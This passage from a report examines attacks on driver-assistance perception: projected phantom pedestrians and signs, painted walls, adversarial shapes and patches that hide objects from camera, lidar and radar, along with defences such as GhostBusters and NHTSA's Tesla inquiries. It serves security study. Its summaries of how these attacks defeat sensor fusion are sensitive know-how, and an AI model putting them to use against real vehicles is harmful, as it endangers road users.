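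According to the researchers, Mobileye saw no flaw, because its device had been shown an image of a sign and had recognised it. Tesla declined to comment because the team had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature in the first car. The researchers replied that this change did not affect the pedestrian and lane results, and they left the stop-sign test out of their first paper. Ars Technica's writer thought the Tesla had mostly reacted reasonably, and slowing by 4 mph on an empty road is a mild response. Hard braking in fast traffic would be more dangerous, but the team did not test that.

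The radar should have received no echo from the projected pedestrian. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Demo* that when the camera and radar disagree in this way, the Tesla treats the image as real. On their project page, they say more cautiously that this is "probably" the result of a "better safe than sorry" policy. They inferred the policy from the car's behaviour, which fits at least two designs. The software may have checked the radar data and disregarded it, or it may never have used radar to confirm pedestrians. In either design, the radar gave no protection against this attack, although a list of the car's equipment would suggest that it did.

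The stop-sign test is weaker evidence on this point. A screen is a solid object that reflects both radio waves and laser light, so a second sensor would have confirmed that something was there.

### How the physical check works

Suppose the camera system identifies a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead. If the pedestrian is real, a body about 1.7 metres tall is at that distance, and the gap is closing at the car's speed. A projected figure has the right colours and outline but none of these physical properties.

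A lidar on the roof, 2 metres above the road, can send a pulse towards the point where the person's chest should be, 1.2 metres up. If someone is there, the pulse returns from 30 metres away. If the figure is only light on the road, the pulse passes above it and hits the road 75 metres away. Neighbouring pulses do the same, and together they show that the space where the camera detected a person is empty.

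The software can use radar for a cruder version of the same check. It looks for an echo from about 30 metres away, in roughly the right direction and with the expected closing speed. A projected image doesn't add to the faint echo from the road.

The check is harder if the picture is on a wall or the side of a lorry. The surface produces a real echo, so a radar with coarse angular resolution might seem to confirm the pedestrian. Lidar can still show that the "person" is part of a flat plane. It might even expose projected lane lines, which have no depth to measure. Road paint usually reflects a laser more strongly than asphalt does, and projected light doesn't change how strongly the asphalt reflects it.

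### Why a designer may let the camera overrule the radar

A missing radar echo is weak evidence that nobody is there, because people reflect radio waves poorly. Suppose a pedestrian reflects a hundredth as much energy as a car at the same distance. A radar signal spreads out on its way to the target and again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. A radar that can just detect a car at 160 metres would then detect the pedestrian only within about 50 metres. It may miss a person beside a parked van at much shorter distances, because the van's echo masks theirs.

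As an invented but plausible example, a camera reports 1,000 pedestrians, of which 990 are real and 10 are false. If the radar misses one real pedestrian in ten, it returns no echo for 99 real people and all 10 false ones. A car that ignored every report the radar didn't confirm would avoid 10 needless stops but fail to brake for 99 people.

Comparing the harm from each error also favors braking. If *p* is the probability that an unconfirmed pedestrian is real, *M* the harm of hitting one and *S* the harm of a needless stop, braking is better when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *S*. If *M* is a thousand times *S*, the car should brake even when *p* is only 1 in 1,000. A much better second sensor wouldn't necessarily change this. If it missed one real person in a thousand, about 1 in 11 unconfirmed reports would still be real, and the car should still brake if hitting someone is more than ten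 times as bad as stopping needlessly.

These calculations describe ordinary driving, in which people rarely project pedestrians onto the road. An attacker creates only false pedestrians and can place them wherever a sudden stop would do the most harm, so a rule that is right on average can be wrong in every attack. Nassi accepted that the alternative to this rule would cause accidents, and told Wired that "mitigating phantoms comes with a price".

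Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the driverless-taxi company Cruise, disagreed in the same Wired article, *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*. He said that lidar would not have been susceptible and that the problem had been solved in cars that use it. He is probably right about projected pedestrians, since a lidar seldom misses a person at close range over several sweeps. He is less convincing about the stop sign on the screen. The Ben-Gurion team tested no car with lidar, so his claim rests on his knowledge of the designs rather than on a failed attack.

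A car can also respond in stages, for example by easing off the accelerator when the camera first detects a possible pedestrian and braking hard only if the next few measurements don't rule the pedestrian out. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in a quarter of a second. That delay is acceptable when the pedestrian is 40 metres away, but not when a child runs out from between parked cars.

### Exposing the picture with the camera alone

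Nassi and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no second sensor. Their software, GhostBusters, examines each road sign that the detector finds and decides whether it is real. It uses four small neural networks, each of which sees only one aspect of the image:

- The context network sees the surroundings with the sign masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures that a sign wouldn't have, such as bricks or leaves showing through.
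- The light network checks whether the sign is brighter than a real one would be.
- The depth network uses the way parts of the scene shift between frames as the car moves, since near objects shift more than distant ones.

A fifth network combines the outputs of the other four. The researchers split the task because a single network tends to rely on whichever clue is easiest, usually brightness, and an attacker then has to defeat only that clue.

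In tests, GhostBusters caught 99.4 per cent of the projected signs without rejecting a real one, compared with 97.6 per cent for a single network. Projected signs fooled seven sign detectors between 81 and 99.7 per cent of the time without GhostBusters, and less than 1 per cent of the time on average with it. It took about a thousandth of a second to check each sign. It was also much more resistant than any of its four networks alone to attacks designed to defeat it.

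The test produced no false rejections, but it used only 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs and been independent of one another, this result would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes 50 signs a day would wrongly reject a real one about every five weeks. The real signs also came from night drives on city streets, so the result may not carry over to other conditions.

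This evaluation covered signs, not pedestrians. The depth check should work better on pedestrians, because a real person has depth that a picture lacks, whereas a real sign is as flat as a picture of one. But all four networks depend on the same camera, so an attacker who blinds it disables them all.

Even so, a manufacturer could add software like GhostBusters to cars already on the road. The researchers also considered messages between vehicles and roadside equipment, like the signed speed limits in the previous section, and concluded that these would reduce an attacker's opportunities but not eliminate them. Pedestrians, for example, don't carry transmitters that could confirm they are real.

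### The painted wall

In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot through a styrofoam wall painted to look like the road beyond it. *Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* (Rivard, 2025) describes the comparison vehicle, a Lexus RX with a lidar, which passed all six of Rober's tests. The Tesla passed three. Of the three it failed, only the wall test resembles an attack. In the other two, the Tesla hit a child-sized dummy in simulated rain and fog, which is evidence about accidents.

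The wall works as an object-hiding attack. Lidar is more useful against it than against the projection, because lidar can detect the wall's solid surface, while the projection produces only a missing return. Under the "either" rule, that detection is enough to stop the car. Radar might not have done as well, since styrofoam is mostly air and reflects radio waves weakly.

Critics pointed out that Rober had used basic Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable paid system, and that the Lexus came from the lidar maker Luminar. The fan site Tesla Oracle, in *Tesla FSD v13 passes the 'painted wall test' while FSD v12 fails* (2025), added that he had engaged Autopilot too late for it to react.

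Rober then released raw footage in which Autopilot switched off 17 frames before the impact. He said he had touched neither pedal, as Tangermann reports in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*. If the video ran at 30 frames a second, 17 frames is just over half a second, or about 10 metres at 40 mph. A hard stop from that speed takes more than 20 metres, so it was already too late for the car to stop when Autopilot switched off. This calculation does not show whether Rober had engaged Autopilot too late.

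Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, repeated the test that month with FSD engaged throughout. In *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall*, Dnistran (2025) reports that a Model Y with Hardware 3 failed on every run, forcing the driver to brake, while a Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 stopped by itself every time. A few days later, Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* reported the same difference between two Model Ys. The 2022 car failed three times and drove through the wall on the last run, while the 2024 car always stopped well short of it.

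The older car failed with FSD as well, which answers the complaint about Autopilot. The repeats also show that a camera-only system can detect a painted wall, so lidar is not the only remedy. The newer car had better cameras, a faster computer and newer software, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. A handful of runs against one kind of wall is also weak evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who can keep adjusting the picture until it works. Hardware 3 was still the more common version on American roads at the time, so most Teslas there did not have the equipment that passed.

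### Later attacks with light and print

An attacker may be able to use a printed image instead of a projector or a screen. *bAdvertisement* (2022) found that the Mobileye 630 PRO ignored a sign's colour and surroundings, and accepted part of a printed advertisement as a traffic sign. GhostBusters' light check would be little help here because print reflects daylight as a real sign does, so detection would depend more on the context check.

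Other researchers have attacked the camera's estimate of depth. Gupta and Passerone describe printed images that blend into the road surface and make camera-based detectors detect three-dimensional objects there. This is a problem for any defence that uses the camera to check its own depth estimate, but a lidar would still measure a flat road.

*PHANTOM* (2025) used a driving simulator to test flat images that look three-dimensional from the driver's viewpoint. The images misled the vision models in every frame at 7 to 8 metres in sunny and cloudy scenes, and in 50 to 100 per cent of frames at 4 to 7 metres in evening and night scenes. A misled car travelling at 20 mph could stop before reaching the image if it braked at once, but at 50 mph it would reach the image in a third of a second and lose only about 5 mph.

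It is less clear how a current car would respond to a projected pedestrian. Tesla has twice replaced the computer used in the original test and has since dropped radar, while *bAdvertisement* used the same Mobileye model as the 2020 study. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps, and most of the studies they survey attack a single sensor in isolation. Such studies can't show whether another sensor would override the camera in a car that has several.

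## Tesla's removal of radar and what followed

The Teslas in the Ben-Gurion experiments had a forward radar. Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y without one in May 2021, and the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022, as Nedelea reports in *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (2022). Tesla then began removing the 12 ultrasonic sensors, which had mainly helped with parking. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022), it dropped them from the Model 3 and Model Y in most of its large markets from October 2022, and the Model S and Model X were to follow in 2023.

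Tesla also stopped using radar in cars that were already on the road. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* describes how version 9 of FSD, released to selected drivers in July 2021, took input only from cameras. Tesla's service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023) covered switching off the radar in some 2021 and 2022 Model S cars. The removal of radar is the closest thing to an experiment in relying more on cameras, but its effects are hard to isolate because Tesla kept changing its software and cameras at the same time.

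Organisations that rate cars reacted first. Fortune (2021) reported that NHTSA's website no longer credited the new Model 3 and Model Y with automatic emergency braking and three other safety features. Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status from cars built after 27 April, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to withdraw its own top award. According to Consumer Reports, NHTSA changed its website after Tesla briefed it on the production change, so the cars had not failed a test. The magazine's score for the Model 3 temporarily fell from 78 to 75. The Next Web's *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Model Y became the first car to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests. A camera-only car can clearly do well in standard tests, but these don't include deliberate attempts to fool it.

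### The case for cameras alone

In an August 2025 post, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the main argument for relying on cameras alone: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He was criticizing Waymo, whose driverless taxis combine all three sensors, and said this ambiguity makes a car more dangerous. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025) reproduces the post to argue against it, but the question has more merit than that headline suggests.

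A second sensor is worth having only if it is sometimes right when the camera is wrong, and only if the designer can tell when that is. Suppose a car is approaching a motorway bridge at 70 mph. The camera shows an open road, but the radar receives a strong echo from the bridge and can't easily tell it from the echo of a stopped car. A car that follows the radar will brake under bridges, while one that follows the camera whenever the two disagree gets no benefit from the radar. InsideEVs gives manhole covers and overpasses as typical sources of false radar readings, and suggests that they may explain some sudden braking in cars that have radar.

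Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's work on AI, told a computer vision conference in June 2021 that the company's vision system was a hundred times better than its radar, which was "starting to contribute noise", as TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports. He admitted that driving by vision alone is technically harder, but argued that people manage it and that once a car can too, the system should work anywhere. The lidar-based systems he was criticising also needed detailed maps that somebody has to keep up to date.

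Tesla addressed the difficulty with data from its customers' cars. Engineers assembled a million ten-second videos in which software had marked the distance and speed of six billion objects. Marking objects after the drive is much easier because the software can run the video in both directions. If the car ahead disappears behind dust in the fourth second and reappears in the sixth, the software can work out where it was in between. The network in the car then learns from the poor images paired with the correct distance and speed. Tesla next ran the new network in the background in customers' cars and compared its output with the old network, the radar and what the driver did. More than 200 triggers picked out cases that looked wrong. Engineers corrected them, added new examples and began the cycle again, completing it seven times.

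Cost supports the same approach. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell University, told IEEE Spectrum that cameras are "dirt cheap compared to lidar", so Tesla can put them in every car it sells and collect data from all of them. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that serving the American taxi market would take millions of vehicles, so the price of each one matters a great deal. Safety systems also prevent more accidents when more people can afford them.

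### Two kinds of disagreement

The usual reply to Musk is that sensor fusion combines readings rather than choosing one. Electrek quotes the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, who says that every sensor has some error and that combining them gives a better estimate than any one alone. He is right when the sensors measure the same object. Suppose the camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 50 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres, and the radar measures it as 46 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. The standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error, so the radar counts 16 times as much. The combined distance is 46.2 metres, with a typical error of 0.97 metres. Even the less accurate sensor improves the estimate slightly, provided the errors are independent and the software uses the correct error sizes.

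Averaging doesn't help at the bridge, where one sensor reports an object at 50 metres and the other reports nothing. The software needs a rule for choosing between them, so Musk's question is a fair one. But removing the radar means the software always relies on the camera, even in cases where the camera is wrong and the radar would have been right.

Musk seems to have accepted part of this. In May 2021 he wrote privately to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. Lambert, who later published the messages, replied with examples and got no answer. Tesla later developed a high-resolution radar for some Model S and Model X cars. According to the fan site TeslaMagz, Musk said that it could not compare with cameras, "so we turned it off". He may be right, but he gave no figures, and the original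 argument was about the cheap, coarse radar of 2021.

Tesla's engineers used disagreement between camera and radar as one of the triggers for identifying when the vision network needed correcting. Karpathy explained that combining the sensors' data is easier offline, with hindsight and people to check the result. A deceived camera can cause the same kind of disagreement, but the car then has only a second or two before it must act. A car without radar can't produce that signal, so Tesla has also lost one way of discovering afterwards that somebody fooled a camera.

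More data would not necessarily fill the gap. Weinberger warned in 2021 that "unique cases you can't train for" will always remain, and an attack that nobody has used yet is one of them. Once an attack has been used, Tesla can collect examples from its fleet and send every car an update, though an attacker can respond by changing the picture. Because the cars share software, an alteration that fools one Model Y will probably fool many others.

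According to the earlier table, losing one of two sensor channels makes it easier either to fake objects or to hide them, but not both, depending on how Tesla's software combined camera and radar detections. The car that braked for a projected pedestrian evidently didn't wait for radar confirmation, so that attack was probably no harder before 2021 than after. Removing radar probably did more to help attacks that hide moving vehicles, which radar detects well. Before the removal, an attacker who hid the car ahead from the cameras might also have had to hide it from the radar. Radar may have helped less with stationary vehicles, because carmakers commonly program their software to ignore stationary radar echoes so that cars don't brake for bridges.

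### Phantom braking

From November 2021, a growing number of Tesla owners complained to NHTSA that their cars had braked on the open road for no apparent reason. The agency had 99 such complaints by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022. That day it opened an inquiry (PE22002) into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives a final total of about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, or about 37 for every 1,000 cars.

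A car with cruise control or Autopilot engaged typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. Many drivers mentioned fast roads, sunshine and shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA found no collisions.

A simple calculation suggests why. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed the front car loses multiplied by the delay. For a loss of 15 mph and a delay of 1.5 seconds, that is about 10 metres. At 70 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of about 62 metres, which would shrink to about 52. For a driver half a second behind, the gap would shrink from about 16 metres to about 6.

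It is less certain that the loss of radar caused the braking. NHTSA writes only that Tesla's data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" to cameras. Braking for shadows is consistent with the loss of radar, since a radar receives no echo from a shadow. But radar also causes false braking, so Tesla may have replaced false alarms at bridges with false alarms at shadows. The 2021 model year includes cars from before and after the change, but NHTSA's summary does not compare their complaint rates, which would have helped settle the question.

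The number of complaints also depends on whether owners think to complain. NHTSA found that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage. An owner who had ignored odd braking in the summer might well report it after reading about it in February. The rise and later fall in complaints therefore overstate how much the cars first worsened and then improved. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The drop is so steep that the updates probably caused much of it. Tesla did not put the radar back, so this supports its side of the argument, although NHTSA notes that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

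The projected pedestrian had already shown that a false perception can make a Tesla brake. The phantom braking complaints mainly show the scale of the problem, since they suggest that something similar happened to thousands of owners without anyone trying to cause it. They don't show that an attacker could cause it on demand, because the braking that drivers reported came from chance combinations of sun, road and software. The absence of collisions isn't very reassuring either, because the cars braked at random moments, mostly with enough room behind them, whereas an attacker could wait until a lorry was following too closely.

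If Tesla stopped the false braking by making the software require stronger evidence of an obstacle, the cars also became more likely to miss real ones. NHTSA has since asked Tesla whether its changes to reduce false braking in poor visibility had this effect.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's other inquiry, PE24031, concerns cars that failed to react. It opened on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which Teslas with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the case covers 3,203,754 cars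 and lists nine crashes, including the fatal one, with six more incidents still to analyse.

In 2024 the alleged defect concerned whether FSD reacts appropriately in poor visibility. By 2026 it concerned whether the system detects that its view has deteriorated and warns the driver. FSD in these cars is a level 2 system, so the driver has to take over when it fails. A driver who doesn't know that the cameras' view has deteriorated may take over too late.

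In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect the conditions impairing its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed similar crashes, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which is weaker than saying it would have prevented them. The update would apparently not have changed the other six.

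Radar could have corrected errors such as losing track of vehicles, because glare doesn't affect it and it can measure the distance to a moving vehicle through fog or dust. It is less clear that radar would have helped with the pedestrian, because people return weak echoes. No one has tested the same software with and without radar on the same foggy roads, and the nine crashes can't substitute for that comparison.

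They can't give a crash rate either. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, and it has had to ask the company how many miles its cars drive in each mode. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) also wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 that the analysis behind Tesla's claims about its fleet's safety was weak and misleading, a letter prompted by a Reuters investigation.

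Fog impairs every camera on a car at once. This common-cause failure leaves a camera-only system with no other view of the road. An attacker who dazzled the cameras would exploit the same weakness, so the crashes are indirect evidence about blinding attacks. They provide almost no evidence about attacks that show a camera something false.

### How a car can notice that it cannot see

An object detector returns an empty list both for an empty road and for thick fog. Because the lists are identical, the planner will drive at the same speed in both cases unless there is a further check. Tesla developed its degradation detection system to provide such a check when it began to remove radar in 2021.

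Tesla has not publicly described the system in detail. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks about two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including how many training images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used and where it set the threshold. These questions suggest that the software is a classifier that learns from labelled examples what an impaired view looks like, scores each new view and triggers a response when the score reaches the threshold. The system can then issue an alert or hand control back to the driver.

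Setting the threshold is difficult because impaired views are rare. Suppose the cameras are dangerously impaired in 100 of every 100,000 minutes, and the classifier catches 95 of those but also flags 1 per cent of the good minutes. It will raise about 1,000 false alerts, so only about one alert in twelve will be real, and drivers will learn to ignore them. A stricter threshold might flag only 0.1 per cent of good minutes. About two alerts in five would then be real, but the classifier might miss 30 of the 100 bad minutes instead of 5.

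In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, but Tesla's explanation isn't public. One possible reason is that there were too many false alerts.

The warning also has to come early. At 65 mph, a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 58 metres in that time and then needs about 60 more to stop. If fog prevents the cameras from detecting a stopped car until it is 60 metres away, an alert at that moment comes too late for the driver to stop. The system therefore has to estimate how far the cameras can see before an obstacle appears, and a camera provides only faint clues to that, such as the contrast of distant lane markings. Radar would make this easier, because if it tracks a vehicle at 100 metres that the cameras have not detected, something is probably wrong with the cameras' view. When Tesla removed the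 radar, it lost this independent check and had to build a substitute that relies on the cameras themselves.

### Clear pictures of something false

Degradation detection checks for missing information. Glare washes out part of the image, fog lowers its contrast and dirt blocks it, and each leaves a recognisable trace. But in a sharp, well-lit image, the impairment score should be close to zero even if the image shows a speed limit sign with one altered digit, a painted wall or a stop sign in an advertisement, because nothing is impairing the view.

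The detector's own confidence score is no better as a warning, because an attacker who designs an image that the network will classify as a stop sign deliberately raises that score. A designer might still use a low score as a sign of trouble in ordinary driving, where it often goes with a poor image. Catching an attacker's image takes a different kind of check, such as the context and depth networks in GhostBusters, or a comparison with a source other than the camera.

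Degradation detection could help against attacks that blind a camera. A bright light aimed at the lens looks much like low sun, so a system trained on glare might well recognise it. The attack would still disrupt the journey, because the car would then require its driver to take over or, if it were a driverless taxi, have to slow down or stop. An attacker who wanted to stop the car could therefore succeed by triggering the safeguard.

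### What photon counting could fix

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a breakthrough called "direct photon counting". According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claims that it eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name appears to mean that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture.

Each point on a camera's sensor measures the light it receives, say on a scale of 4,096 levels. Ordinary processing turns these readings into a picture with perhaps 256 levels, which is enough for a person looking at a screen. In the simplest version, every 16 raw levels become one. A grey car that appears close to the sun might differ from the bright sky around it by only ten raw levels, and processing can erase that difference. A network that works from the raw readings could still find the car. The idea is sound and may work well for moderate glare.

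A camera has limits that no processing can remove. Where light saturates the sensor, detail is lost before any software can process the image. Fog and dust also scatter light before it reaches the camera. If visibility is 100 metres by the usual definition, a dark object at that distance keeps 5 per cent of its contrast with the sky, and at 150 metres it keeps about 1 per cent. A camera that could detect one-fifth as much contrast would therefore extend its range by only about half.

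Reading light more exactly helps even less against deception. An altered digit reflects real light and a projector emits it, so a more exact reading would only record the misleading image more accurately.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of the feature, a list of the cars that have it, and, for each crash, an assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection. The agency has also listed 15 statements by Tesla and Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether they imply more capability than the system has. Such claims are relevant to the crashes because a driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road in fog.

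### "Radar Saves Us"

The most discussed request in NHTSA's July letter concerns "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already given the agency. NHTSA writes that the document "appears particularly relevant" to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system, and asks for the messages, test records and safety assessments behind it.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* concludes that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss. It also repeats reports that engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing the radar. If Electrek is right about the document, it could contain the comparison that the crash reports lack. But its contents are not public, and the title would also suit a study of old crashes, a plea from one engineer or a summary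 of an argument that Tesla later rejected. Even a thorough study of fog and glare would be about accidents, and would be relevant to attacks only if it recorded how often the radar corrected a camera that was wrong despite a clear view.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, it asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, including the ones about this document and photon counting. NHTSA moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). As of early December, NHTSA had not published the answers, Tesla had announced no recall over the issue, and the inquiry was still open.

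## Attacks that defeat systems combining cameras with other sensors

Since 2021, researchers have attacked systems that combine cameras with lidar, radar or both, and many of the attacks have worked. Some fooled every sensor at once, while others deceived only the camera and succeeded because of how the software merged camera data with data from the other sensors. The researchers were testing an assumption usually made by critics of Tesla's decision to drop radar, that a second sensor would have corrected the cameras when they were wrong.

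### Where a wrong picture enters

Suppose a van has broken down ahead of an automated car, and somebody has altered the van's rear so that camera software doesn't recognise it. The car's lidar still measures a surface the size of a van. Whether the car brakes depends largely on the stage at which its software combines the camera and lidar data.

In early fusion, the software combines data from the sensors before looking for objects. It might project each lidar point into the camera image and attach the colour of the pixel it lands on. The points on the van keep their correct positions but carry misleading colours. A single network then processes the coloured points, so the system never produces a lidar result free of the camera's error. The projection also needs precise calibration. If the software has the angle between the sensors slightly wrong, some of the van's points take on the colour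 of the road beside it.

In late fusion, the camera and the lidar each produce a finished list of objects, and a rule then compares the two lists. The altered picture removes the van from the camera's list but can't change the lidar's, so it can do harm only through that rule. A rule that accepts objects on either list keeps the van, while a rule that accepts only objects on both lists discards it. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) write that developers may prefer such rules partly because engineers can read and test them. They note that two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, used rules of this kind.

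Feature-level fusion, also called mid-level fusion, comes between the two. One network turns the image into features, which are numbers summarising such things as how strongly a patch resembles the edge of a vehicle. Another network does the same for the lidar points, and later layers combine both sets. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, use some simple algebra to show how an error spreads from there. Take two image features, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and three lidar features, *b*₁ to *b*₃. Each fused feature is a weighted sum of all five:

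*c*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*a*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*a*₂ + *w*ᵢ₃*b*₁ + *w*ᵢ₄*b*₂ + *w*ᵢ₅*b*₃

If the altered van changes *a*₁ by Δ, each fused feature changes by *w*ᵢ₁Δ. With a Δ of −2 and weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the three fused features change by −1, −0.4 and −0.2. The camera's error reaches all three, even though every lidar reading was correct. A weight of zero would block the error, but training rewards accuracy on ordinary roads, where pictures are seldom deceptive. It therefore does not keep useful weights small as a precaution.

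Some designs process data from two sensors in sequence, using detections from the first to decide where to look in data from the second. If the camera comes first and its software misses a van, the system may never use the radar echo from that van.

### One object that both camera and lidar missed

Before 2021, published attacks on driving systems had targeted the camera or the lidar alone, so designers could argue that at least one sensor would always be right. Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that would defeat both. Changing an object's shape affects both sensors, since a dent moves the lidar points and also changes the outline and shading in the image. A printed pattern would not defeat both, because it changes the object's colour and lidar mainly measures shape.

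The researchers started from digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. A program repeatedly adjusted each shape by a few centimetres to make both the camera and lidar networks less likely to detect it. The researchers then inserted the altered objects into 100 recorded road scenes and ran four pairings of camera and lidar software from Apollo and Autoware on them. They counted a success only when both networks missed the object, so a system that accepts a detection from either network would also have missed it.

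The software missed the altered cone and bench in all 100 scenes and the toy car in 91 to 97 of them, depending on the pairing. It detected the unaltered versions every time. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8 of 100 scenes, so ordinary damage to a cone on a building site would probably not have this effect.

In terms of the earlier table, the attacker still had to fool two channels, but one object fooled both, making this a deliberately designed common-cause failure. Both sensors depend on neural networks that have learned the normal shape of a cone, so they share this weakness even though they work on different physical principles and have few other weaknesses in common.

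The physical evidence is more limited. The team lost access to its lidar-equipped car early in the project, after testing only the lidar. In those tests, the software detected an altered cube in 1 of 108 lidar frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain one. To test both sensors together, the researchers built a model road at roughly one-seventh scale. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20. Only the last test, a simulation, checked whether the error would affect braking. Apollo drove a simulated car at 30 km/h, and the car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100.

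Existing defences helped only a little. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate with the cone from 100 to 66 per cent without harming normal detection, but an attacker who knew about the smoothing could probably design around it. Retraining one of the camera networks on altered objects lowered the rate for the bench to 69 per cent. Cao and colleagues thought adding radar might make the attack harder, but warned that an object's shape also affects its radar echo.

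### Attacking only the camera

Cheng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could fool camera-lidar models by attacking only the camera. They chose five of the most accurate such models published in 2022, all of which use feature-level fusion, and added adversarial patterns to recorded images without changing the lidar data. In one attack the pattern was part of the background, and in the other it was on the vehicle they wanted to hide.

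The researchers measured the background attack by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones, averaged over types of object. In the most quoted result, the score fell from 0.824 to 0.353. For pedestrians alone, it fell from 0.990 to 0.242. These figures come from one version of a model called BEVFusion, in one scene where the car was waiting at a traffic light. The researchers designed the pattern on the first 245 frames of the recording and tested it on the other 245. The score of a second version of BEVFusion fell from 0.886 to 0.553, and those of the other three models hardly changed.

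The difference seems to come from the network that processes the images. The three unaffected models used a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Both versions of BEVFusion used a transformer, which also relates distant parts of the image to each other, so a pattern in one place can alter what the network computes about a pedestrian somewhere else. Retraining one version of BEVFusion with the convolutional network, which requires no extra sensor, mostly confined the vulnerable parts of the image to the objects themselves.

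The pattern on the vehicle affected all five models. Their average confidence that the vehicle was there fell from 0.727 to 0.151, while their detection of everything else in the scene stayed the same. This is the more worrying of the two results because the lidar data still contained the whole vehicle at the right distance and size, but the fused networks gave that data too little weight to make up for the camera image.

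The researchers tested neither attack on a vehicle. The background pattern lost nearly all its effect beyond about nine metres. A car approaching at 50 km/h would normally have detected a pedestrian long before getting that close, and its tracking software could keep track of the pedestrian over the last few metres. The danger is probably greatest for a car that is stationary or just moving off, like the one at the traffic light.

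### Hiding a vehicle from three sensors

Adding radar didn't prevent the attack. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) used two small objects to keep a vehicle continuously hidden from the camera, lidar and radar of a following car. The following car was a real Lincoln test car, which makes this the most realistic of the three early demonstrations.

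Cao and colleagues searched for one shape that would mislead two networks. Zhu and colleagues had already studied ways of deceiving lidar and radar separately, and they built objects that combined these effects with one aimed at the camera. An attacker needed only one kind of object to make all three sensors fail, though each failed for a different reason.

The researchers measured success by recall, the share of frames in which at least one of the three sensors detected the hidden vehicle. This is the strictest test for an attacker, who must fool all three sensors at once. Even a rule to brake whenever any one sensor detects a vehicle would not have protected the car, although it would have forced the attacker to do everything the researchers did. That takes far more preparation than defacing a sign, because the objects and their positions had to be worked out by simulation in advance, and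 the objects then had to stay in the right places relative to two vehicles.

All three of these projects hid real objects. Khan and colleagues used false light signals to make a false object appear to both camera and lidar, but only in a software simulation.

### Camera-dominated fusion in 2026

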